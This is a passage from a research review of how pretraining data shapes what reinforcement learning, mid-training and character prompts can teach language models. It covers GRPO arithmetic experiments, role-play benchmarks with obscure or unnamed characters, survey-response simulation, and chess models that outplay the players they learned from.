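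Occasional success matters because of how the training algorithm works. Zhang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model has nothing to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues allowed six attempts per problem. With a 1% chance of success on each attempt, about 12,000 of the 204,800 training problems would yield at least one correct solution in a single pass. With a one-in-a-million chance, only about one would. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle and argues that a curriculum can take a model past its original limit. Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting a model as it improves, because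 it starts to sometimes solve problems that were once out of reach.

### New combinations of known steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied what a model learns when it passes its old limit. They pretrained a small network to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right single letter in at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take more than 256 tokens.

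With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained network solved 62.5% of the easiest problems but none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into steps that were absent from the pretraining text, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". By about the 12,500th round of training, combinations of successive rules had become more common than single rules.

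The researchers compared this with a simpler method, which keeps a model's successful attempts and trains it to imitate them. Imitation improved results faster at first but then levelled off, and it taught the network many invalid shortcuts. Training on a successful attempt copies everything in it, including mistakes that happened not to affect the answer. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k₁ of the successes and k₀ of the failures. GRPO then changes the frequency of that step roughly in proportion to:

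k₁ / n − k₀ / (G − n)

If an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures, its rate in successes minus its rate in failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so training discourages it. With imitation, the model would instead learn to copy the shortcut from the two successes.

This comparison doesn't remove every flaw, because a bad step that rarely causes failure can still persist. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem in their arithmetic experiments by also rewarding correct intermediate steps, which raised pass@1 by 4% to 5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

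Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model, to simplify logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model could find compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It also applied its new shortcuts to circuits with different variables and to a type of circuit for which training had never required them.

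This evidence weakens the claim that a model can combine an agent's skills only if it has already seen an agent combine them. The combinations were new, although pretraining had supplied every basic rule. The emergence of new strategies also depended on whether the pretraining text had organised those rules into reductions that reinforcement learning could later compress. This kind of training is therefore more likely to work for an agent that combines common skills in a rare way than for one that depends on a basic skill the model never learned.

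### Chess with and without the games

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained general language models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, but they levelled off far below expert strength. The base models lacked basic chess skills and often struggled with the rules themselves. Training on examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning produced no further gains. The study attributes the plateau to too little chess in pretraining.

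Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, started instead with networks of between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, pretrained on records of human games. After some training on example lines of analysis, the networks were trained on puzzles through reinforcement learning, with a reward only for getting every move right.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the networks already preferred. On hard ones, it could make the networks play correct moves that they had almost never played, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. As a result, pass@1 rose consistently, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat, and sometimes fell slightly, for all but the smallest network. A model can therefore learn to do new things without its pass@k rising, because losses on some problems offset gains on others.

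A network's pretraining loss predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Networks pretrained for longer also gained more from each tenfold increase in the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, and this gain grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The same pattern appeared in a billion-parameter language model that Shen and colleagues pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

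Spending part of the computing budget on reinforcement learning can still work better than putting it all into pretraining. For a 20-million-parameter chess network, the best share for reinforcement learning was about 5% with a small budget and rose to 32% with larger ones. Once the network had a good enough start, practice often helped more than additional games to imitate.

Human examples are not always necessary, either. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, learned chess from self-play alone. Shen and colleagues say this approach is not yet practical for reasoning in language, because there are too many possible sequences of words and an untrained model almost never earns a reward. Pretraining makes early success likely enough for reinforcement learning to begin. Language models have since achieved superhuman results in some fields (discussed in a later section).

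### A rare setting at different shares

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much pretraining text about a rare setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can work there. They pretrained models mainly on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. The rare setting was school problems, which all had two operations and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the 10 billion pretraining tokens. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems of every length, half about zoos and half about schools.

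Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the models' skill to school problems when those problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but it succeeded at 1%, even on school problems with 20 operations. Sufficient exposure raised pass@128 by up to 60%. The pretraining data contained no school problems with more than two operations. The models learned long calculations from zoo problems and needed only enough short school problems to apply the same method there.

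On shorter school problems, the models mostly reused calculation patterns from the zoo text. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, they produced more new patterns, especially when pretraining had included enough school problems.

A role can likewise be rare because its subject matter is unfamiliar, even though its reasoning is common. The experiment suggests that a model needs a small amount of relevant text to learn such a role, but not examples of its hardest tasks. With less text, the model probably makes too many basic errors in the new setting to produce a correct solution that training can reward.

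However, 1% is not a general threshold, because the share needed depended on what the examples showed. In another run, school problems made up only 0.1% of the pretraining text, which was too little in the experiment above, but this time they covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning then succeeded, and school performance improved substantially even when it used only zoo problems.

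Exposure during reinforcement learning also mattered. Zhang and colleagues took models whose pretraining text contained 1% short school problems and varied the share of school problems in reinforcement learning. A share of 0% or 1% produced little transfer, but 10%, or about 20,000 problems, raised pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 percentage points. Larger shares added little. Even a model trained only on school problems at this stage kept its ability on zoo problems.

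A separate experiment varied how many moderately difficult problems pretraining included. Reinforcement learning helped most when 20% of the problems were near the top of the pretraining range, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 percentage points. When pretraining included more of these problems, the final models performed better but reinforcement learning contributed less. A small gain from reinforcement learning can therefore mean that pretraining already taught the skill well.

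### What the threshold means for larger models

The shares in these experiments are large amounts of text in absolute terms. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, roughly the length of 750 novels. If a short school problem and its solution take about 200 tokens, the models that succeeded were trained on half a million of them, and those that failed at 0.1% were trained on 50,000. Few obscure kinds of agent have that much text of their own, let alone text with so many examples of one simple skill.

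If the success of reinforcement learning depends on the absolute number of relevant tokens, 100 million could be enough for a frontier model, even though they would make up only 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. If it depends on their share of the corpus, the developer would need 100 billion, ten times Zhang and colleagues' entire pretraining corpus. Their experiment can't distinguish these cases because every model had the same size and trained on the same amount of text.

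The requirement is probably lower for larger models. Gu and colleagues found that the threshold share for recalling biographies fell slightly faster than the number of parameters rose. If their exponent held here, going from 100 million to 100 billion parameters would lower the threshold by a factor of about 2,800, to roughly 0.0004%. That figure is very uncertain, because it extends a result about factual recall to a different skill and a much larger model. Still, the calculation shows why a threshold measured in a 100-million-parameter model may be a poor guide to the largest models.

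The artificial text also limits the comparison because Zhang and colleagues' models were trained only on arithmetic stories. For them, a change from zoos to schools was a major change of subject. A general model has already been trained on text about schools, zoos and thousands of other settings. It can often connect a new setting to familiar ones, which should reduce the amount of specific text it needs. But rare mathematical methods or forms of planning may have fewer similar examples in the corpus.

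### Telling a hidden ability from a missing one

Whether a model lacks an ability or merely fails to show it makes a large difference to how much training it needs. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. They record the model's loss on each training example before the model learns from it, and subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples:

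excess description length = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

The sum estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed from the training data. It is near zero for random labels, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and its loss starts at 1 bit per example. If the model already has the ability and needs only a few examples to start using it, its loss might fall to 0.1 bits after five examples, for a total excess of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits above that final loss. If the model has to learn the ability from scratch over 10,000 examples, with an average excess of 0.45 bits, the total is 4,500 bits. The final accuracy could be the same in both cases.

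*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to models of several families and sizes on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to bring out a large part of a model's maximum performance.

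The measure can understate learning when the ability is rare. Donoway and colleagues show that learning something about rare inputs adds proportionally little to average performance. A model could learn a new skill that matters for one test example in a thousand, and its total would still be small. To study a rare agent's skills, researchers would need a test made up mainly of situations that require those skills.

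*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited how many parameters training could change. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, 100 parameters would store about 200 bits, or about 25 characters of plain text. That is far too little to hold a complex skill, so most of the ability must already have been in the model.

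Larger models appear to have more abilities that a little training can bring out. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on as few as 29 examples of reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1. The version with 32 billion parameters gained substantial reasoning ability. The versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters became better at predicting similar reasoning text, but their reasoning improved only slightly or got worse. A small model could likewise learn to copy a rare expert's style without gaining the expert's skill.

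### Mid-training as a remedy

If a model lacks the foundations for reinforcement learning, developers can add them in mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training that continues text prediction on selected data. Gandhi and colleagues did this for Llama with filtered mathematical text. Zhang and colleagues also point to *OctoThinker* (2025), in which Wang and colleagues mid-trained Llama models on structured reasoning text. After reinforcement learning, these models performed comparably to stronger Qwen models.

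Zhang and colleagues compared mid-training with reinforcement learning by splitting a fixed computing budget between them in different proportions. Both phases used problems at the edge of the model's competence. The model imitated worked solutions during mid-training and had to find its own during reinforcement learning. The best combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

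The best way to divide the budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the goal. Spending 20% on reinforcement learning gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, for which mid-training supplied worked solutions. On the harder problems, which neither phase included, models did better when 80% went to reinforcement learning. With larger budgets, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on those problems, presumably because the longer training gave the model enough time to build on its occasional successes.

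Mid-training makes the pretraining frequency of a way of reasoning less important, provided that developers know what is missing and can find or generate examples of it. A few hundred million tokens of worked solutions are a negligible share of a web-scale corpus but can make up most of a short mid-training phase. Such text is easier to write for arithmetic than for an agent whose reasoning no available person or model can demonstrate.

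## How well models play obscure characters and uncommon people

Researchers have also tested portrayal directly by having models play characters from little-read books, characters with their names hidden, and groups of ordinary people. When the prompt includes a good description, obscurity hurts a model's performance surprisingly little. The larger failures mostly have other causes.

### Characters from little-read novels

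Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARCANE*, tested whether models can play a character as they are at a given point in a novel. They divide each character's development into arcs, each following one trait or relationship through several phases. Harry Potter's sense of justice, for example, moves from punishment in the first book to forgiveness in the fifth. They ask the model the same question at every phase. If a former bully asks for help ten years later, the early Harry should refuse, the middle one hesitate and the late one agree. Another model scores each answer from 1 to 100 against a reference answer for that phase. The questions are set in scenes from the novel, in new situations in its world, or in a different era.

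The main test set has 1,754 questions about 25 characters from five well-known books, including *Anna Karenina* and *Don Quixote*. A smaller second set, added to check whether models were relying on memory, has 253 questions about 7 characters from Anthony Trollope's *He Knew He Was Right* and George Gissing's *The Odd Women*. Readers download each of these two books from the free library Project Gutenberg a little over 1,000 times a month, compared with about 81,000 times for *The Count of Monte Cristo*.

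The table shows the scores of four general-purpose models with two kinds of prompt. The first kind contains only the character's name and the current chapter, and the second adds the character's arcs up to that chapter.

| Model | Name only: well-known, little-read | With arcs: well-known, little-read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2, 35.0 | 43.1, 43.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.7, 39.5 | 50.1, 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.9, 51.6 | 59.7, 60.3 |
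| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.4, 49.6 | 62.4, 60.6 |

When given only a name, the models score 1 to 4 points lower on the little-read novels. When they are also given the arcs, this gap mostly disappears, and three of the four models do slightly better on the little-read novels. The choice of model matters far more, since both DeepSeek models lead Qwen3-8B by about 15 points or more in every column.

The comparison between the two sets is rough. They use different questions, and nobody checked the arcs or questions for the little-read novels by hand. Both of those novels have had more than a century of readers and critics, so their characters are much less obscure than most people who ever lived. The same automated process wrote the arcs and the reference answers, so an arc partly reveals to the model which reading of the character will score well.

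A comparison within the well-known books also suggests that a description helps slightly more when a model knows less about the character. Song and colleagues split the 25 characters into 6 central and 19 supporting ones. In all six models they tested, including two they had trained for the task, adding the arcs helped more with the supporting characters, though only by 0.3 to 2.2 points.

### Hiding the name

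A character's name lets a model use what it learned about that character in training. If researchers remove the name and leave the description unchanged, any drop in performance shows how much the model relied on that knowledge.

Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the character's name with a placeholder in two collections of role-play dialogues, then restored it in the answers before scoring. In the Chinese collection, which has 77 characters, a scoring model rated how well each answer fitted the character, from 1 to 5. With names hidden, GPT-4o's average fell from 2.88 to 2.79, Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 3.25 to 3.23, and Llama 3.1 405B's stayed at 2.91. Only GPT-4o's fall was statistically significant, so the paper's general conclusion that hiding names degrades performance is based on small differences.

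However, the test probably understates how much a character's name helps a model. Peng and Chen hid only the name of the character being played, so Harry Potter's profile still listed Ron and Hermione as friends, and a model could easily infer who he was.

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using stories that the models did not know. It used twenty short stories from 2026 magazines and twenty unpublished Chinese drama scripts. The researchers masked the names and kept only stories that none of the tested models could continue or identify. They stopped each story 50% to 70% of the way through and had a model write a card describing each main character's traits, manner of speech, relationships, private knowledge and goals. Six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then played the characters from that point on.

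At five points in each story, the researchers interviewed the characters in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the interviews couldn't affect the plot. Average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100 for every model, and usually didn't decline as the story went on. When the researchers took away GPT-5.5's cards, it could at first infer the characters from the scenes already played, but its answers matched the cards less and less as the story grew longer.

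These characters presumably never appeared in the pretraining data, yet a card in the prompt was enough to keep most of them recognisable. The interviews were a fairly easy test, though, because most of the answers were on the card. Between 17% and 34% of the characters, depending on the model, failed a stricter standard that required consistently high scores and no knowledge of other characters' secrets.

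### Groups of ordinary people

Success with fictional characters may not carry over to real people, because fictional characters often have exaggerated traits (*PersonaArena*, 2026). A miser in a novel can be miserly in every scene, which makes him easier to capture in a short description than a real person.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested models on real people by combining 20 datasets of human answers. These include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model does not play an individual. It reads a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, and predicts what share of the group chose each answer. The score compares this prediction with an even split between the options:

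score = 100 × (1 − error of the prediction / error of an even split)

The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If 70% of a group chose A and 30% chose B, an even split has an error of 0.2. A prediction of 60% and 40% has an error of 0.1, so it scores 50. An overconfident prediction of 95% and 5% has an error of 0.25 and scores −25, although it identifies the more popular answer. In practice, the researchers divide by the average error of an even split across the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when a group splits evenly.

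The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. All 45 date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the differences between them are still informative. Within a family, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of parameter count. The post-trained Qwen2.5 models scored −12.0 at 3 billion parameters, 23.8 at 32 billion and 27.6 at 72 billion.

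Across eight models, the scores correlated at 0.94 with results on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with results on competition mathematics. Giving models more time to reason barely changed the scores. Predicting how people will answer therefore seems to depend more on broad knowledge than on working through a problem, which may be why larger models do better.

Hu and colleagues also measured how much models' scores fell when the prompt specified one group within a population, such as people aged 30 to 49, instead of the whole population. Scores fell most for groups defined by how religious their members are (9.9 points), followed by political views (5.0) and religious affiliation (4.8). They fell least for age (1.5) and gender (1.2). The researchers chose questions on which groups differ sharply, so the losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller.

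### Scarce text or narrowed answers

Scarcity does not explain this ranking well. Religious people are common, and both they and people with strong political views have written an enormous amount. Some smaller groups within these categories could still be scarce in the training data, since the study did not count the text by or about each group. A simpler explanation is that religion and politics may divide people more than age or gender do on these questions. A model that adjusts its answer too little for the group would then make its largest errors on religion and politics.

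Post-training has a clearer effect. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (the answers are evenly spread). Near the bottom of this scale, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at about 0.8, above which post-training lowered scores. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that post-trained models predict the variety of human dialogue less well than base models do.

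The researchers estimate that post-training raised scores by 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.7 points by making answers less varied. Part of the difference could also come from how the researchers measured predictions, since they used the probabilities the base models assigned to the answer letters but had the post-trained models state percentages in words.

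Base models give a wider range of answers, but that does not make them good simulators. The highest-scoring one reached only 15.9. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter base model on psychology experiments preserved more of its range than general post-training did, but the fine-tuned model scored 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the general assistant.

Even the best models often scored below zero on questionnaires about Machiavellianism and conspiracy theories, and on ratings of jokes. Conspiracy theories are common on the internet, so Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training inhibits such perspectives. That is plausible for Machiavellianism and conspiracy theories but doesn't obviously explain the low scores on jokes. GPT-4.1 also scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so models do not fail at every outlook their developers would discourage. A later section covers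 how safety training affects the playing of villains.

### How typical text distorts a character

A model can also portray a character wrongly even when it has all the knowledge and skill it needs. The online essay *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* describes asking ChatGPT to review nonexistent films in the voices of fictional characters known for their honesty, such as Spock from *Star Trek*. An honest character would admit that he had never heard of the film, but ChatGPT wrote each review as if the character had seen it.

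According to the essay, this happens because people who haven't seen a film rarely answer questions about it online. The text therefore contains few admissions of ignorance, even though ignorance is common, and a model that predicts the usual reply will give an opinion whichever character it is playing. Several commenters suggest instead that asking for Spock's review implies that the film exists in his world and that he has watched it, in which case ChatGPT played him correctly.

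Both accounts fit the film reviews. The essay's account is more convincing for another of its examples, in which ChatGPT confidently compared two imaginary websites, because that request involved no fictional world. If the essay's account is right, the problem here depends on how often the reply, rather than the character, appears in the pretraining data. ChatGPT knew who Spock was and could easily have written "I have not heard of this film." It probably would have done so if the prompt had said that Spock hadn't heard of it.

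A model can also write something often even though it is rare in its training text. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using simple requests such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Just over half mentioned a lighthouse. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of contemporary novels.

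Only one of the four models, OLMo 3, has public training data. The 11 words were rare in its pretraining text, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data (about 3.9%) contained any of them. Since the list also includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor", the share of stories about lighthouse keepers called Elias must be smaller. But the words became more common over the course of post-training, appearing in 3.0% of stories in the first stage, where the model imitates examples, 8.0% in the second, where it learns which of two answers people or other models prefer, and 10.9% in reinforcement learning.

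Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but did not test, that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, both of which are common in the other stories, and so leaves them with a few safe ones. Whatever the cause, 3.8% of the examples had a disproportionate influence on the output, so the number of examples in the training data is a poor predictor of which characters a model will write. The study measured what the models tend to write and did not test how well they can write other stories. A model that doesn't produce an unusual character from a vague request may still be able to write one.

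### What a description can replace

A detailed description of a character can replace most of what a model would have learned in training about the character's knowledge, relationships and values. It conveys the character's voice less well, and it does not fully determine what the character will do.

How much detail the prompt needs depends on what the model learned about the character in training. Song and colleagues replaced each full arc with a single line naming only the trait and the current phase. This cut the prompt from about 10,000 characters to 300, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-32B scored within 2.6 points of their full-arc results on every measure. When given the arc of another character from the same novel, Qwen3-32B did no better than with a name alone. The researchers tested the short version only on the well-known books, where a label such as "Divided self and concealed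 attachment" can draw on what a model has learned about Anna Karenina. The same label would convey much less about a character absent from the training data.

A description may also need to use words that are common in the pretraining text. After hiding the names, Peng and Chen added each character's four-letter Myers-Briggs personality type to the prompt. GPT-4o's score rose from 2.80 to as much as 2.98, though the other two models' scores barely changed. Adding scores on the Big Five, a scale that measures five personality traits, generally helped less. The researchers suggest this is because people discuss Myers-Briggs types online far more, which would give models more chances to learn how each type behaves. The comparison is weak because only 9 characters in the Chinese collection had Big Five scores.

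Voice is harder to describe. Peng and Chen found that when a model played a character without the character's name, its answers had less of the character's tone and emotion. Playing Draco Malfoy this way, a model still kept the relevant events and his contempt for Harry. Adding a personality type restored some of the missing tone and emotion. Modern models' imitations of period writing had a similar weakness. Samples of the person's speech will probably help more than adjectives, as example sentences did with Kalamang.

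A character card also has limited control over how far a character will go. Zhang, Xu and colleagues rated what characters did at each important decision in their stories on a five-step scale, from giving way to using force, threats, theft or deception. They compared each action with what the card called for and with what the same model did without the card. The characters' actions fitted their cards 80% to 86% of the time, but at about three-quarters of the decisions, the model's action fitted the card even when the card was removed.

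The models fell short most often when a card called for extreme behaviour. They did something milder 20% of the time when the card called for crossing a line, but only 3% of the time when it called for the character to keep pressing. One character, Isolde, considers herself above all moral limits. The model playing her expressed this belief perfectly in every interview, but backed down at a moment when her card called for force. It backed down in the same way when it was run without the card.

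This caution may also help explain why the stories stalled. The author resolves the central conflict in 39 of the 40 originals, but only 7 of the 240 versions the models played ended with a goal achieved. Part of the difference could come from the set-up, since nobody in the simulation planned an ending, as an author would. The study had no famous characters for comparison, so it can't show whether obscurity made the models more cautious. But the models were also cautious when they had no character to play, which suggests that the limit is mainly their own propensity for caution and would affect a well-known character too.

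Fine-tuning a model on other characters can improve its portrayal of obscure ones. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on characters from twelve other novels, then tested it on characters from the two little-read ones. Its score rose from 39.5 to 46.7 with only a name in the prompt, and from 51.5 to 65.2 with the arcs. Some of this gain may reflect familiarity with the test, because the same process produced the training and test questions. But the gain was nearly twice as large with the arcs as without them, which suggests that much of what the model learned was how to use a description.

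## Whether imitation can produce an agent more skilled than its sources

The characters in these tests were no more capable than the people who wrote them. An agent more skilled than anyone in the corpus is an extreme case of rarity, because no text there depicts one. Reinforcement learning can teach a model things absent from its corpus, but it is less clear whether a model can surpass its sources just by learning to predict them.

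### Predicting an author and being one

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting someone can take more ability than being that person. He is replying to the common argument that a model trained to imitate people has no reason to become more capable than they are. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the list could choose the primes first and multiply them, which is easy. A model reads the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists writing a paper only had to run their experiment and write down what happened, but a model has to predict the result.

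In the comments on the post, one reader objects that comparing the difficulty of the two tasks makes little sense, because human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replies that he only meant to rebut the claim that imitation can't make a model smarter than its sources. This narrower point is sound, since training still rewards better predictions after a model passes human level.

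But a model doesn't necessarily learn every ability that training would reward. Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers, and another commenter doubts that a network of realistic size could predict text that well. Lists of factored numbers are also rare, so under Huang and colleagues' utility rule, a network would gain little from devoting capacity to them.

A model may also have an ability that never appears in what it writes. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes that person will make. She makes the same mistakes when she plays that person, though she is less error-prone herself, so her extra ability makes the performance more accurate but not more competent.

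Whether a model shows the ability therefore depends on the text it is predicting. A model that could predict the prime factors listed after a product would factor any product a user typed in, but a model that could perfectly predict a mediocre chess player's moves would play mediocre chess.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Chess players have ratings, so researchers can measure whether a model plays better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of online games. Each network was trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The records included moves and results but no rules or ratings. The researchers estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

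The ratings depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest options. If a model assigns an option the probability p, then at temperature T it chooses that option with a probability proportional to:

p^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, a model that gives one option a 60% probability and another 40% chooses the first option 60% of the time. At 0.1 it chooses that option 98% of the time, and near zero it almost always does.

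At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 should win about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. Those two networks exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the network with a cap of 1500 never did.

Suppose that players find the best move 60% of the time in every position and scatter their errors over many other moves. A network that reproduces their play exactly also finds the best move 60% of the time. If it instead always chooses the most likely move, it finds the best move every time, although none of the players did. This is like holding a vote among the players, which the best move wins because their errors are split among many others.

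A majority vote among players fails when most of them make the same mistake. If 60% of them choose the same bad move, a network that always picks the likeliest move will choose it every time, and so do worse than the players it learned from. The questions in TruthfulQA pose the same problem, because the most common answer on the internet is false.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player if every player is equally likely to have produced each move, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores. They also prove that a low temperature can let a model trained on a single player surpass that player, provided that the player usually knows the best move and errs at random. A rare expert's occasional mistakes therefore need not limit a model that has enough of the expert's text to distinguish those mistakes from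 the expert's skill.

Across 100 games by the network with a cap of 1000, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. The lower temperature also increased how often it chose Stockfish's preferred move, from 23% to 30%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that the network avoids many of those blunders.

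Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third network failed because stronger players vary less in their mistakes. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 lacks some of what a player rated 2000 understands. In positions that occurred in many games, players' moves did become less varied as the rating cap rose. But these positions were mostly from openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once.

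Network size is another possible explanation. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network of the same size on games with an average rating of 1690 and judged that it could not reach that level. If a network with 50 million parameters can't play much better than 1500 whatever games it learns from, the highest cap left it no room to improve.

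Low temperatures also improved language models' scores on a reading test, so the effect is not specific to chess. But Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. A move can win the vote only if many players already choose it.

### Pooling what different people know

People often make the same errors, but a model can still surpass them if they know different things. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of errors that differ between sources *skill denoising* and describes two other ways a model can surpass its sources. In *skill selection*, the model follows whichever source knows the subject. In *skill generalization*, it combines knowledge from several sources to answer a question none of them could answer.

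The researchers tested all three with a knowledge graph, a network of facts that link people, places and other things. They gave everything in the graph an invented name, so that no model could have learned the facts beforehand. Simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and some false ones, wrote short paragraphs about the graph. After training on the paragraphs, a model had to complete statements of the true facts.

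Denoising requires the experts' errors to be independent. In one test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest in a different way. A small model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, models were about as accurate as the experts.

Selection requires experts in different subjects who write mostly about what they know. Take a lawyer who answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer with the opposite strengths. Each averages 60% across the two subjects. If the lawyer writes 90% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes the rest, a model that imitates this text will answer legal questions correctly at a rate of:

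(0.9 × 90%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 84%

If the cryptographer wrote an equally large share of the text about cryptography, the model scores 84% there too. It then outscores both people overall, even without a low sampling temperature. If the two people wrote equal amounts about both subjects, the model would score only 60%.

In the experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, though it was lower when the experts wrote more often about subjects they didn't know. A model can therefore play someone who is expert in everything by drawing on thousands of ordinary specialists, even if the corpus contains no such person.

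Generalization proved much harder. Suppose one expert knows where a woman was born and another knows who is mayor of that town. Neither can name the mayor of her birthplace, but a model that has learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the individual facts and on up to 80,000 combined facts that a single expert could have supplied. They then tested it on combinations that no single expert knew.

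The model recalled individual facts almost perfectly, but it combined facts from different experts correctly only 34% of the time. Guessing from which names often occur together would have scored 20%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of combined examples in the training text, and reached 37% when the individual facts appeared in more varied wording. It rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, which splits a question that no expert could answer into two that could each be answered by some expert.

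This result partly supports the claim, used to defend the frequency argument, that a model needs examples of how an agent combines its skills. The model did need to see facts combined, but the examples that helped it were of other combinations. A corpus may therefore not have to contain the particular combination that a rare agent uses.

Abreu and colleagues note that their account leaves out *skill discovery*, in which a model would learn something that none of its sources knew even in part. An agent far beyond human ability would probably need some skills of that kind.

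### Telling a chess network to play like a stronger player

If a corpus contains both strong and weak players, a model might also play better when its input suggests a strong player. Karvonen found that a simple readout of a chess network's internal activity could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. The training data did not include ratings, so the network must have learned to estimate skill because doing so helps predict the next move.

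Karvonen then calculated the network's average activity during 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted its average during 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this difference to the network's activity should make it play as if the players were strong, and subtracting it should make it play as if they were weak. The table shows the resulting scores against Stockfish's weakest level, with a draw counting as half a win.

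| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| 50 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

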